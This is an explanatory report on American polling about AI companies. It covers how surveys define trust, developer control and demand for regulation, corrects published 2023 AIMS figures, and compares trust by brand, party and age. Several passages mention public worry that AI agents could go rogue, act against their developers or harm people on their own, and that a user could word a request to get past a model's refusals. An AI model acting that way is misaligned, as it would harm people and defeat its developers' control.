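# Public trust in AI companies, belief in their control over their models, and demand for regulation

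## What do "trust", "control" and "demand for regulation" mean in this research?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies are firms, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, that develop advanced AI models. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, pollsters and academics have often asked the public about these companies and possible government rules for them. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organisation, asked 5,119 US adults how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 59% answered "not too much" or "none". *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,320 US adults that summer, found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

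People may want the government to regulate AI because they doubt that companies can control their systems. But some may hold both opinions simply because they dislike new technology or distrust big business in general. Many people also want regulation without expecting it to work well, since 67% of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Pollsters use "trust", "control" and "regulation" for several different things, so the terms need to be defined before anyone can work out whether doubt about companies leads to demand for regulation.

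### Trust

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found the word "trust" more than a hundred times per paper on average, although only about a tenth of the papers studied trust specifically. Researchers use the word for the reliability of a system, faith in an institution and even feelings about a chatbot. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) gives trust as an example of a "construct", something researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from questions about, say, reliability, integrity or competence. Different questions will therefore measure different things.

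Much of this work draws on a definition from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party", in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control that party. The paper distinguishes trust from cooperation. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because she knows a manager will punish the colleague for any treachery. Similarly, someone may use a chatbot every day because their job requires it, without trusting the company behind it.

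Mayer and colleagues identify three qualities that make one party seem trustworthy to another: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a specific domain. Benevolence is a wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles which that person finds acceptable. Their example is a junior employee who wants a mentor who knows the profession and the company, and whose conduct matches his words. Even with such a mentor, she may hesitate to confess her mistakes unless she thinks he is attached enough to her to protect her. A mentor who means well but does not know whom to tell what could also seriously harm her career. The three qualities often go together, but each can vary without the others.

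Two categories of trust are enough for discussing AI companies. *Competence trust* is confidence that an organisation can do what it undertakes, and corresponds to ability. *Motive trust* is confidence that it means well and keeps its word, for example by putting safety before profit, and covers benevolence and integrity. Mayer and colleagues list a 1970 paper by Kee and Knox that already named competence and motives as the sources of trust. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a review of research on programmers and their AI tools, also groups benevolence with integrity and treats ability separately.

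Merging benevolence and integrity loses the difference between a firm that doesn't care about its users but keeps its promises and one that means well but is unreliable. But the 1995 model describes one person trusting another, and it treats benevolence as a personal attachment, which a company cannot have to each of its hundreds of millions of users. "Motives" is a broader term, as Mayer and colleagues remarked, because it covers things like the pursuit of profit, which is a large part of what people suspect AI companies of.

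Suppose a company publishes its failures and delays products whenever its safety staff object, yet its models keep doing things that its engineers never intended and cannot reliably prevent. A sensible observer would trust its motives but doubt its competence. Now suppose another company's models do exactly what it intends, which is to keep teenagers talking to them for as many hours as possible. The observer would trust this company's competence but not its motives. The two companies call for different rules. A law against deceiving customers would do nothing about the first company's problem, and the second company would easily pass a test of whether its models obey their developer.

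Ability is also specific to a domain. Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee who is excellent at technical analysis but whom nobody would trust to meet an important customer. Similarly, an AI company may be very good at building powerful models and much worse at governing what they do. *Perceived developer control*, the belief that a company can make its AI systems behave as it intends and can correct or stop them, is therefore one narrow kind of competence trust. Someone could think OpenAI has excellent engineers and still not believe that it can control its models.

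Many trust scales measure trust in AI itself rather than in the companies that make it. *From tools to thieves* (2025) applied the three-part model to AI, with statements that AI will give accurate output (ability), have a positive effect on most people (benevolence) and be safe and secure to use (integrity). *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) also started from competence, benevolence and integrity, and added items on emotional warmth and on whether users can check the system's sources. Opinions of a product and its maker can differ. Anthropic (2026), itself an AI company, had the polling firm YouGov survey nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and 75% rated AI as good as or better than humans at research, but this does not show that they trust the companies that build it.

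When pollsters do ask about companies, their questions often mix competence with motive. Pew Research Center's question, for example, uses the word "responsibly", which covers both. A respondent who has no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly may think them greedy or incapable of it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) averages three answers into one score for trust in the AI industry: how far people trust the companies in general, whether they think the creators of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) put "safety over profits", and whether they think developers can control their AI. This is a reasonable measure of overall trust, but a low score could come from doubts about either motive or competence. CBS News (2026) asked only about motives: whether AI companies were trying to make tasks easier for people, to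 replace human workers or to give themselves more power.

### Control

"Control" is, if anything, more ambiguous. FAI's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a short article from an American think tank, uses the word to refer to workers' say over their own careers, businesses' ownership of the systems and data they use, and AI "falling out of human control". At least four senses matter here.

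The first is a developer's control over its own model. Bullock and colleagues took their data from the Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which includes a question on whether "the creators of an AI can control all current and future versions" of it.

A developer's control over its own models is different from humanity's control over AI in general. If a chatbot insults customers against its developer's wishes, the developer has failed to control it, but humanity has not lost control of AI. Humanity could also lose control while a developer keeps it, if a company with perfect command of a very powerful model used it to put itself beyond everyone else's reach. A poll by AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, covered humanity's control (summarised in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow,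 2026). Respondents rated how important it was for the US government to "ensure that AI stays under human control" (*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

*Personal control* is a person's sense of having a say over how AI is used in their own life. Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives* asked how much control people felt they had over "whether AI is used in their lives". Someone whose bank, employer and doctor have all adopted AI may feel they have no control, no matter how well its developers control it.

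Lastly, trust can concern a company's authority to decide where the technology goes. Anthropic asked whether people trusted AI companies "to make decisions about how AI is developed and used". Someone can think a company is skilful and decent and still believe it should not make those decisions for everyone.

Military polls use "control" in another sense. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) reported on "human control", meaning whether a person should make the final decision before any use of lethal force. This kind of control concerns how an army uses a system on a particular occasion, and a general can insist on it whatever he thinks of the developer.

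### Demand for regulation

Demand for regulation is stated support for binding government rules on AI. Rules differ in how much they take out of a company's hands, and one can picture them as a ladder:

1. Disclosure: a company must publish information about its models, including accidents, but may otherwise do as it likes.
2. Testing: somebody has to check a model for dangers before customers get it.
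3. Licensing: a company needs a regulator's permission to build or release certain models at all.
4. Slowdown: the government limits the pace of development.
5. Ban: the law forbids some kind of AI outright.

This ranking of policies by strictness is rough. Legal liability, which makes companies pay for harm after it happens, has no obvious place in it. The burden on companies also depends on a policy's scope. A ban on conscious machines might cost today's companies very little, whereas requiring a licence for every chatbot would cost them a great deal.

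Some questions do not specify a rung on the ladder. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done "too little" or "too much", someone who wanted warning labels and someone who wanted the data centres closed could both answer "too little". Bullock and colleagues distinguished a "softer" slowdown from a "stronger" ban, but even the slowdown is near the top of the ladder. One of the three statements in their slowdown measure also expresses support for "public campaigns to slow down AI development", which are not regulation.

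Supporting a measure is also different from prioritizing it. In Anthropic's survey, 71% said the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, but when respondents picked three measures from a list of ways to make AI serve humanity, only 27% included slowing it down for safety. Part of this gap exists because people can want government involvement without wanting a slowdown. The format also matters, because picking three measures means leaving others out. On a scale of importance like AP-NORC's, respondents can rate everything extremely important.

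The question becomes even harder to answer when it mentions a possible downside of regulation. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked registered voters which was the bigger risk, letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Limited regulation was chosen by 43% and strict rules by 33%, while 23% were not sure. Someone who favours regulation in general could easily be in any of these groups.

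### How to read the surveys

A *representative sample* is a small group whose make-up matches the population's closely enough to stand in for it. The best way to get one is to choose people at random, which AP-NORC does with what it calls a probability-based panel. Opt-in panels are cheaper. People sign up themselves, and the pollster fills quotas for traits such as age, sex and education. YouGov worked this way for Anthropic, and the AIMS survey drew on similar panels. Pollsters then weight the answers, counting members of under-represented groups for more. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) describes weights based on government population figures and the results of the 2024 presidential election. Weighting can correct only for traits the pollster has measured. If people who join online panels are more at ease with computers than others of the same age and education, weighting won't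 correct for the difference, which could bias a survey about AI.

The *margin of error* is the allowance for chance differences between a survey's sample and the whole population. Annenberg's was about 3.5 percentage points at 95% confidence, which means that if the centre repeated the survey many times, about 95 in every 100 results would fall within 3.5 points of what it would find by asking everyone. Larger samples have smaller margins (Pew's was 1.6 points), and parts of a sample have larger ones (nearly 5 points for each half of Annenberg's respondents). Changes between surveys are also uncertain. The share of Americans who thought the government had done too little on AI rose from 65% in Annenberg's spring survey to 68% in the summer, but the centre's range for the true change ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 7, so the share may not have changed at all. Opposition to new data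 centres nearby clearly did rise over the same months, by 12 points. The margin covers only chance, and Fox News warned in the notes to its own poll on AI rules that the wording and order of questions can also influence results.

Offering a "not sure" option can change a poll's results. When Pew asked about the pace of AI, 63% said it was advancing too quickly, 19% at about the right pace and 2% too slowly, while 16% chose "not sure". In AP-NORC's poll seven months later, 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, leaving almost nobody undecided. The share saying "too fast" was nearly the same, but the other two answers were more common in the AP-NORC poll, probably in part because undecided people had to pick an answer. The share of people who are unsure also depends on the topic. In Annenberg's surveys, 1% were unsure whether the government had done enough, and 33% were unsure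 whether Washington or the states should take the lead.

Researchers also have to decide how to score such answers. For their yes-or-no questions, Bullock and colleagues scored "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7. This is defensible, but an average of 4 could then mean that everyone was unsure or that respondents were evenly split between "yes" and "no".

A *correlation* measures how closely two answers move together, from −1 (as one rises the other always falls) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (the two always rise together). Bullock and colleagues studied 1,099 adults and found a correlation of 0.60, strong by the standards of opinion research, between support for slowing AI down and perceived risk, meaning how likely and how serious people thought the harms of AI were.

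A *regression* estimates the same sort of relation while holding other measured things constant, such as age, income and trust in government. Researchers measure these things on different scales, so they often convert them to standard deviations (SDs), which measure how widely people's answers spread. With other factors held constant, each extra SD of perceived risk went with 0.49 SD more support for a slowdown. On the survey's seven-point scales, people who were 1.6 points more worried about AI were about three-quarters of a point more supportive of slowing it. Bullock and colleagues count a coefficient below 0.20 as small and one above 0.50 as large.

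None of this establishes cause. If people who doubt the companies also want regulation, their doubt may have led them to want it. Or they may have wanted it first, because their politics already favour strict regulation of business, and judged AI companies accordingly. A general unease about technology may also explain both opinions. A regression can rule out only the alternative explanations that researchers measured, and a survey taken at one moment, like the AIMS data that Bullock and colleagues used, cannot show which opinion came first.

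Experiments can better isolate how belief in developer control affects demand for regulation. A researcher randomly splits a sample, gives one half information meant to change its view of developer control, and compares what the two halves then want from government. Because the split is random, the groups are alike, on average, in everything else. But the information may change more than views of control, since a story about a model that escaped its developer's control is also frightening and may make the company seem careless.

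## Do people believe AI companies can control their models?

The most direct survey question about whether people trust AI's creators to control their systems dates from mid-2023. Roughly 27% of US adults did, 46% did not, and the rest were unsure. Nobody appears to have repeated the question since. Polls from 2026 mostly measure how much people worry about AI doing harm, rather than what they believe about the companies.

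### The AIMS question of 2023

Between May and July 2023, the Sentience Institute, a US non-profit think tank, asked 1,099 adults whether they trusted that an AI's creators "can control all current and future versions of the AI". The question was part of a supplement to its AIMS survey, and people could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". The institute reported in a press release, *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT*, that 27% said yes. Many of the other 73% were unsure rather than distrustful. The institute also claimed that low trust "translates to widespread support for slowdowns and regulation". It did not test that link in the release, though Bullock and colleagues later used the question in a regression.

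The share of respondents who were unsure is unclear because the published figures contain mistakes. In a longer summary, the Sentience Institute gave 27% yes, 27% not sure and 26% no, which adds up to only 80%. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) gives figures to one decimal place, but they add up to about 97%. Its figures for the next survey question, on whether governments have the power to regulate AI's development, do add up to 100%.

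| Source | Question | Yes | Not sure | No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute summary | Developer control | 27% | 27% | 26% | 80% |
| Anthis and colleagues | Developer control | 26.9% | 24.1% | 45.9% | 96.9% |
| Anthis and colleagues | Government power to regulate | 52.0% | 24.1% | 23.9% | 100% |
| Probable true figures | Developer control | 26.9% | 27.2% | 45.9% | 100% |

Two errors would explain all of this. The "26" in the summary is probably a typo for 46. The 24.1% "not sure" figure for developer control is the same as the one for the government question, so someone probably copied it from there. If 26.9% said yes and 45.9% said no, 27.2% were unsure, which matches the 27% in the summary.

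Bullock and colleagues provide a way to check this, although their paper has a mistake of its own. On their 7-4-1 scoring of "yes", "not sure" and "no", they print an average of 4.84 for developer control, which would mean people leaned towards trusting developers. But they print the same average, with the same standard deviation, for the government question, and the answers to the government question do produce it:

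7 × 0.520 + 4 × 0.241 + 1 × 0.239 = 4.84

The real average for developer control follows from Bullock and colleagues' three-question trust score, which averages 3.34. The other two questions average 3.42 and 3.19, so the third must average about:

3 × 3.34 − 3.42 − 3.19 = 3.41

The probable true figures in the table give almost the same result:

7 × 0.269 + 4 × 0.272 + 1 × 0.459 = 3.43

Rounding in the published averages is enough to explain the difference. If only 26% had said no, and everyone missing from the summary's total had been unsure, the average would have been about 4.0. The mistake also seems to be only in the printed table, because if Bullock and colleagues had used 4.84 in their calculations, their trust score would have averaged 3.82 instead of 3.34.

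This correction is still an inference, and the "not sure" figure comes from subtraction. Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues have put the raw answers to their *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* online, so a count would settle it. The correction to the "no" figure matters most here because the faulty summary makes the public look evenly split. On the corrected figures, people who doubted developers' control outnumbered those who trusted it by about five to three.

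### What a "no" could mean

The question sets a very high standard. Someone who thinks a company can control 99 out of 100 versions of its model should answer "no", because the question is about "all" versions. So should someone who is satisfied with the control of today's models but expects not to be in ten years. Someone might also answer "no" because some developers let anyone download and alter their models, and then can't control what the altered versions do.

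Many respondents probably had something much more powerful than ChatGPT in mind. The Sentience Institute told them that "robots/AIs" included virtual copies of human brains and entities that might exist only in the future. About 70% thought that AI was likely to become more intelligent than people, or already was. The median respondent, leaving aside people who thought these would never arrive, expected artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what a human mind can) within two years and superintelligence within five (by 2028), so the phrase "future versions" may have been frightening.

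Some of the doubt may have extended to the models available in 2023. Anthis and colleagues report how far respondents thought that current large language models could do various things, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). The average was 46 for maintaining goals that are safe for humans and 44 for seeking power. These averages suggest limited confidence in the models, but they could also come from people who had no idea and left the slider where it was. We therefore can't tell from them how much of the 46% "no" was about current models.

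Another difficulty is that the question begins with "Do you trust", so people may be judging the companies' character as well as their ability. Asked whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits, 23% of the same people said yes, 29% were not sure and 49% said no, which is very close to the pattern for control. Bullock and colleagues also found that people answered their three questions about the industry fairly consistently (Cronbach's alpha was 0.76, where 1 is perfect consistency). People who doubted developers' control therefore tended to doubt their motives too.

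People may have one overall opinion of AI companies and give it in reply to whatever a pollster asks. Or they may doubt companies' control because they doubt their motives, reasoning that a company in a hurry to make money will do too little of the work needed to keep its models under control. On a seven-point scale of trust in different parts of an AI system, respondents gave engineers an average of 4.19 and companies 3.42. Since engineers are the people who would do the work of controlling the models, this suggests that technical skill was not the main worry.

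People in the same survey were more hopeful about humanity's control over AI, with 57% agreeing that "Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems". Comparing this with the 27% who trusted developers exaggerates the difference, because the Sentience Institute excluded people with no opinion from the 57%. Excluding them from the developer question too raises the 27% to 37%, which is still 20 points lower.

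Part of that gap could come from the question format. People tend to agree with survey statements, and the 57% includes everyone who agreed only "somewhat". The survey used both formats to ask about governments, which allows a rough check. On the yes-or-no question, 69% of those who were sure of their answer said governments have the power to regulate AI's development. On the agree-or-disagree question, 71% agreed governments have the power to enforce such regulations effectively. The wording differs here too, but the format doesn't seem to have made much difference, so it is unlikely to explain all 20 points.

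Differences between the questions could explain why people seemed to have more faith in humanity than in the companies. "Powerful AI systems" is a looser phrase than "all current and future versions", so it is easier to be optimistic about. Humanity also has options that a single developer lacks, since governments can step in, or everyone can agree not to build something. The optimism was also shallow, or at least mixed with considerable pessimism, as 48% of respondents in the same survey agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction.

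### Worry about control since 2023

The 2023 supplement was a one-off. The Sentience Institute ran the next wave of its main survey in November and December 2024, and *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports no new result for the developer-control question, but its findings are relevant to how the question should be repeated. The study covered 1,099 people from the institute's usual panels and 1,510 from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants for studies. The Prolific group was far more used to AI (64% had had a conversation with one, against 29% of the usual sample) and saw it as less of a threat, and adjusting for demographic differences between the groups did not remove the gap. A new survey that used Prolific might therefore find more confidence in developers because it had reached different people.

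The same problem affects comparisons between polling organisations. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, Anthis and colleagues reused some questions that YouGov had asked that April. In YouGov's poll, 57% thought AI was likely to become more intelligent than people, compared with 70% in the supplement. The two polls were about three months apart at most. Opinion may have moved a little in that time, but the choice of panel and the preceding questions probably account for much of the gap. Small differences between a poll from 2023 and one from 2026 are therefore weak evidence that opinion has changed.

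Worry about human survival has grown by more than that. In the AIMS supplement, 52% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In September 2026, after a series of warnings about rogue AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Quinnipiac's wording is milder, since something can threaten human survival without ending it, and this would have raised its figure somewhat. But differences in wording and survey panels are unlikely to explain all of the 21-point gap, so the worry has very probably increased.

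CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, comes closer to the subject of control. It found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Such a model would presumably be acting against its developer's wishes, which would mean the developer had lost control of it.

People can worry about AI and still believe that developers can control it, because worry depends on how bad a loss of control would be as well as how likely it is. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that a company will lose control of a dangerous model may reasonably be very worried, while believing that the company can almost certainly control it. Conversely, someone who thinks developers have very little control over their chatbots may not be worried at all if they also think chatbots are too weak to hurt anybody.

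Other questions are even less related to developer control, though they sound similar. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), published in July, found that 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes. Such outcomes can occur even when an AI works as its developer intended. For example, a chemist could use AI to design a pesticide and find out years later that it kills bees. The survey also found that 51.7% expected valuable unintended outcomes, so many people evidently expected both kinds. These answers seem to reflect a general sense that new technology is unpredictable more than a judgement of OpenAI or Google.

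The polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 people about personal control, and 48% said they worried about losing control over decisions that affect their lives because of AI. Ortutay and Sanders reported that roughly eight in ten Americans think it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. This shows what people want to happen, but not whether they expect the companies to manage it.

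People's doubts about whether developers can control their models may come partly from chatbot errors. No company wants its chatbot to invent facts, so a chatbot that does so is not behaving as its developer intends. Most people have never seen an AI agent go rogue, but many have caught a chatbot getting something wrong. In Verasight's survey, 55% disagreed that they trust AI tools to give them accurate information. FAI found that voters' top worry about AI was trust in the models and their reliability, just ahead of job losses. No pollster seems to have checked whether the people who complain of errors are also the ones who doubt that developers can control their models.

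These polls surveyed only Americans, so they can't show whether people in other countries, such as China or Germany, have the same doubts about the companies whose models they use.

### Misuse is a different doubt

The Quinnipiac University Poll also asked people whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm themselves. Humans were the greater concern for 52%, and AI agents for 33%. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% said without prompting that neither would harm humanity.

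The question made people choose, so the third of Americans who picked autonomous agents are not necessarily the only ones concerned about them. With 73% concerned about a threat to human survival, many of those who picked human misuse presumably worry about agents too. The answers do suggest that when Americans imagine AI doing serious harm, more of them think first of people misusing it than of AI acting against its instructions.

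People can fear misuse without doubting that developers control their models. Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers. If the developer never limited such requests, the model has behaved as it was built to, and the complaint against the company is that it was careless or greedy. If the harm comes from a government that uses AI to spy on its citizens, or from the AI company itself, good control over the model makes things worse, because a model that reliably follows instructions is more useful to someone with bad intentions.

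Misuse and loss of control sometimes overlap. If the developer had trained its model to refuse to help with break-ins, and the criminal got around this with a cleverly worded request, the model would have done something its developer had tried to prevent. A person who doubts that companies can make such safeguards work therefore doubts their control over their models. Quinnipiac did not ask which humans respondents had in mind or how they expected the harm to happen, so its results don't show how many of the 52% were thinking of a case like this.

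The distinction also affects how a company could reassure people. Proof that its models always obey it would reassure someone who fears rogue agents, but not someone who fears what the company or its customers will tell the models to do.

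## How much do people trust AI companies, and why?

Pollsters have asked far more often about general trust in AI companies than about developers' control over their models. In surveys of Americans from late 2025 and 2026, between 15% and 33% expressed trust or confidence in the companies or their leaders, and much of that range comes from how the questions were worded. There is good evidence that people doubt the companies' motives, but much less evidence on whether people doubt the companies' competence.

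### Levels of trust

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) gives the full results of its February survey. Anthropic ran a much larger survey, of people aged 16 and over, in November and December 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives the latest results of its research with Bentley University. Pew also asked about the leaders of technology companies in November 2026 (Ludwig, *Key finding*, 2026). *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) describes a University of Southern California (USC) survey of 2,980 people in October.

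| Survey | Trust in whom | To do what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI companies | Make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 15% trust them |
| Gallup | Businesses | Use AI responsibly | 27% "a lot" or "some" |
| Pew Research Center, February | US companies | Develop and use AI responsibly | 33% at least "some"; 59% "not too much" or "none" |
| Ludwig (Pew, November) | Leaders of technology companies | Act in the public's best interests | 33% have confidence |
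| USC | Big technology companies | Do what is in society's best interest when developing data centres | 71% do not trust them at all |

These surveys measure trust in companies to do different things. Anthropic's figure is probably the lowest partly because its question was about companies' authority to make decisions, not just their conduct. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a question from 13 November, doesn't specify what the leaders would be trusted to do, so each respondent has to decide that.

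"US companies" and "businesses" also include banks and retailers that use AI, and Americans trust these slightly more than the companies that make AI. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) covers a survey of 1,048 US adults, who were asked on 6 May whether various organisations could be trusted to use AI responsibly. *Net trust*, the share who said yes minus the share who said no, was −7 points for banks, −11 for retailers, −14 for AI companies and −18 for large technology companies.

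The answer options matter at least as much. In Pew's February survey, 2% of Americans had "a great deal" of confidence in AI companies, 6% had "quite a bit" and 25% had "some". The total with confidence is 8% or 33%, depending on whether "some" is included. "Some" is the middle of Pew's five levels, but Gallup counts it as trust.

In Pew's survey, 21% of respondents had no confidence at all in US companies, while 71% in the USC survey did not trust big technology companies at all. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in the eight months between the surveys, so the difference probably comes from the questions. USC asked about "big tech" rather than all US companies, and its question concerned data centres, which had become unpopular in their own right. The USC result is therefore weak evidence of how many people completely distrust OpenAI or Anthropic.

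### Has trust fallen?

Trust in AI companies has been low for some time and has changed little. In Pew's surveys, 59% of respondents had little or no confidence in the companies in both August 2024 and February 2026. Gallup's 27% is down from 31% in 2025 but somewhat above its figures for 2023 and 2024. Morning Consult, which asks about individual AI brands every day, found that their average net trust rose from about 6 points in January 2025 to 12 that October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Laughlin notes that the decline began as the press reported layoffs, deepfakes and harm to chatbot users' mental health. It is plausible that these reports lowered trust, but the timing alone doesn't establish it.

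Trust in AI itself has fallen further. The share of Americans who do not trust it "at all" rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026, according to the same report. But AI's popularity has not declined steadily. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that 46% viewed AI favourably in early October, up from 42% a month before, while unfavourable views fell from 51% to 45%. Both results concern AI itself, so they are only weak evidence about trust in the companies.

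### Motives and competence

In the 2023 AIMS supplement, only 23% of respondents thought the creators of large language models put safety over profits. Newer polls have found similar doubts. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) gave 2,064 adults in May a list of possible reasons why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted to gain more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance science and medicine and to make tasks easier, so some people must have chosen both selfish and helpful motives.

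The CBS News answers are about the companies' goals, which are only part of trust in their motives. If a company said openly that it planned to automate people's jobs, someone could hate the plan and still think the company was honest.

Morning Consult's May survey covered honesty as well, and it put statements about motives next to statements about ability. These are the shares of Americans who agreed with some of them:

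| Statement about US AI companies | Agree |
|---|---|
| They make information easier to access | 31% |
| They help to advance medical and scientific research | 30% |
| They are innovative and their technology is impressive | 24% |
| They are sincerely interested in limiting harm from their products | 13% |
| They are upfront about limitations and risks | 13% |
| Their leaders are generally credible and trustworthy | 12% |
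| They dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risks | 33% |
| They prioritise profit over the public good | 31% |
| Untrustworthy people run them | 28% |

About twice as many people credited the companies for what they build as for their sincerity or openness, though all of these shares were low. At least 60% agreed neither that the companies' leaders are trustworthy nor that they are untrustworthy, so most Americans may not have a firm view of these companies' character.

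People also bring up companies' motives when they aren't choosing from a list of answers. When YouGov had an AI interviewer talk to Americans about AI, 32% discussed corporate responsibility, a theme that included companies' profit motives and their openness about what their products can do. The participants opted in and do not represent the country, but their answers make it less likely that people suspect the companies' motives only because pollsters suggest it.

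Far less evidence exists on competence, and most of it is about making useful products. None of Morning Consult's 32 statements was about whether companies can control their models. The closest was perhaps that companies respond quickly when their products cause harm, and 13% agreed with it. Someone who disagrees could think that the companies don't care, or that they don't know how to fix the problem.

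Concern about privacy is just as ambiguous. In Pew's February survey, 71% thought that increased use of AI would make their personal information less secure. People could give that answer because they doubt a company's motives and expect it to sell their data, or because they doubt its competence and expect hackers to steal the data.

Distrust of AI companies' motives is better documented than doubt about their control over their models. But pollsters have rarely asked about control, so distrust of motives may not be more common. When the Sentience Institute asked about both in 2023, they were almost equally common.

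### Differences between companies and their leaders

People have milder opinions of individual companies than of the industry. Morning Consult asks whether people trust each brand "to do the right thing", and lets them answer that they have no opinion. The following figures come from Laughlin and combine March and April 2026, with the two trusting answers added into one total and the two distrusting answers into another.

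| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Net trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 15% | 47% | +23 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | +21 |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | +9 |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | +8 |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +8 |
| xAI | about 9% | 11% | 80% | about −2 |

Most of these scores are positive, but "AI companies" as a group scored −14 when Morning Consult asked about using AI responsibly. This may be partly because people associate "Gemini" with a handy tool, and "AI companies" with an industry that could affect their jobs. A person with no opinion of xAI can also have a strong opinion of the industry. A small positive score is also poor for a consumer brand. Of the 198 product categories that Morning Consult tracks, AI had the tenth-highest distrust among people who knew the brands, and tobacco had the highest.

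Gemini gained 6 points of net trust in the year to April 2026, the only large gain among these brands. xAI lost 5.5 points, Meta AI 5 and OpenAI about 2, while Anthropic gained about 1.

Anthropic does better in a ranking that leaves out people who don't know a company. Axios (2026) reported that it ranked 15th for reputation among the 100 most visible companies in the United States. The Harris Poll (2026) surveyed 18,523 people for the ranking and had them rate only companies they were at least somewhat familiar with. In Morning Consult's data, nearly three-quarters of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic, so its high rank reflects the views of a fairly small group.

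Some polls about the companies' leaders don't let people answer that they don't know. In August 2026 a poll for the broadcaster CNBC asked over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted "to act responsibly on AI". Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, reports that 69% did not trust Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) reports that 31% did. These shares add up to 100%, so the results have no separate category for people who were undecided or had never heard of Altman.

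Many people are probably unfamiliar with Altman. When the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a US campaign group, offered "don't know/no opinion" as an answer in a January poll, 44% of respondents chose it for him, while 30% viewed him unfavourably and 26% favourably. Among those with an opinion, about 53% were unfavourable. The two polls covered different age groups and asked different questions, but unfamiliarity probably explains some of the gap between 53% and 69%.

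The young adults' other answers also suggest that many respondents did not recognise the less famous names and chose "don't trust" to be safe. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was trusted by 29%, compared with 26% for Google's Sundar Pichai and 24% for Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Yet Americans trust Gemini much more than Meta AI.

### Party, age and income

Pew's overall figure stayed at 59% because Republicans became less doubtful of the companies while Democrats became more doubtful. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats were doubtful in 2024, compared with 53% and 65% in February 2026. Gallup, however, found that Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly dropped from 41% to 35% in a year, though they were still the most trusting political group in 2026.

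The gap between Republicans' and Democrats' views is larger for some companies than for others. Axios reported that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, and noted that the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between. The Washington Times (2026) reported a 1-point gap for Anthropic.

Doubt about motives seems the most likely cause of the new partisan gap, since a change of president gives people reasons to reconsider whose interests OpenAI serves but no obvious reason to reconsider its engineering. In the Tech Oversight Project poll, 42% thought that events like a White House dinner for Altman, Zuckerberg and other technology leaders give companies undue influence over policymakers. However, some people may simply approve of whatever they associate with their own party.

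Young adults have become less trusting. Gallup found that the share of 18-to-29-year-olds with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% between 2025 and 2026, while the share with none rose from 29% to 41%. Morning Consult's average net trust in AI brands was 4 points among Generation Z and 18 among millennials. Laughlin notes that Generation Z gives lower trust scores to consumer brands in general, so some of its distrust has little to do with AI. Americans over 65 gave ChatGPT even lower net trust than those under 30 did, and people aged 30 to 44 gave it the highest.

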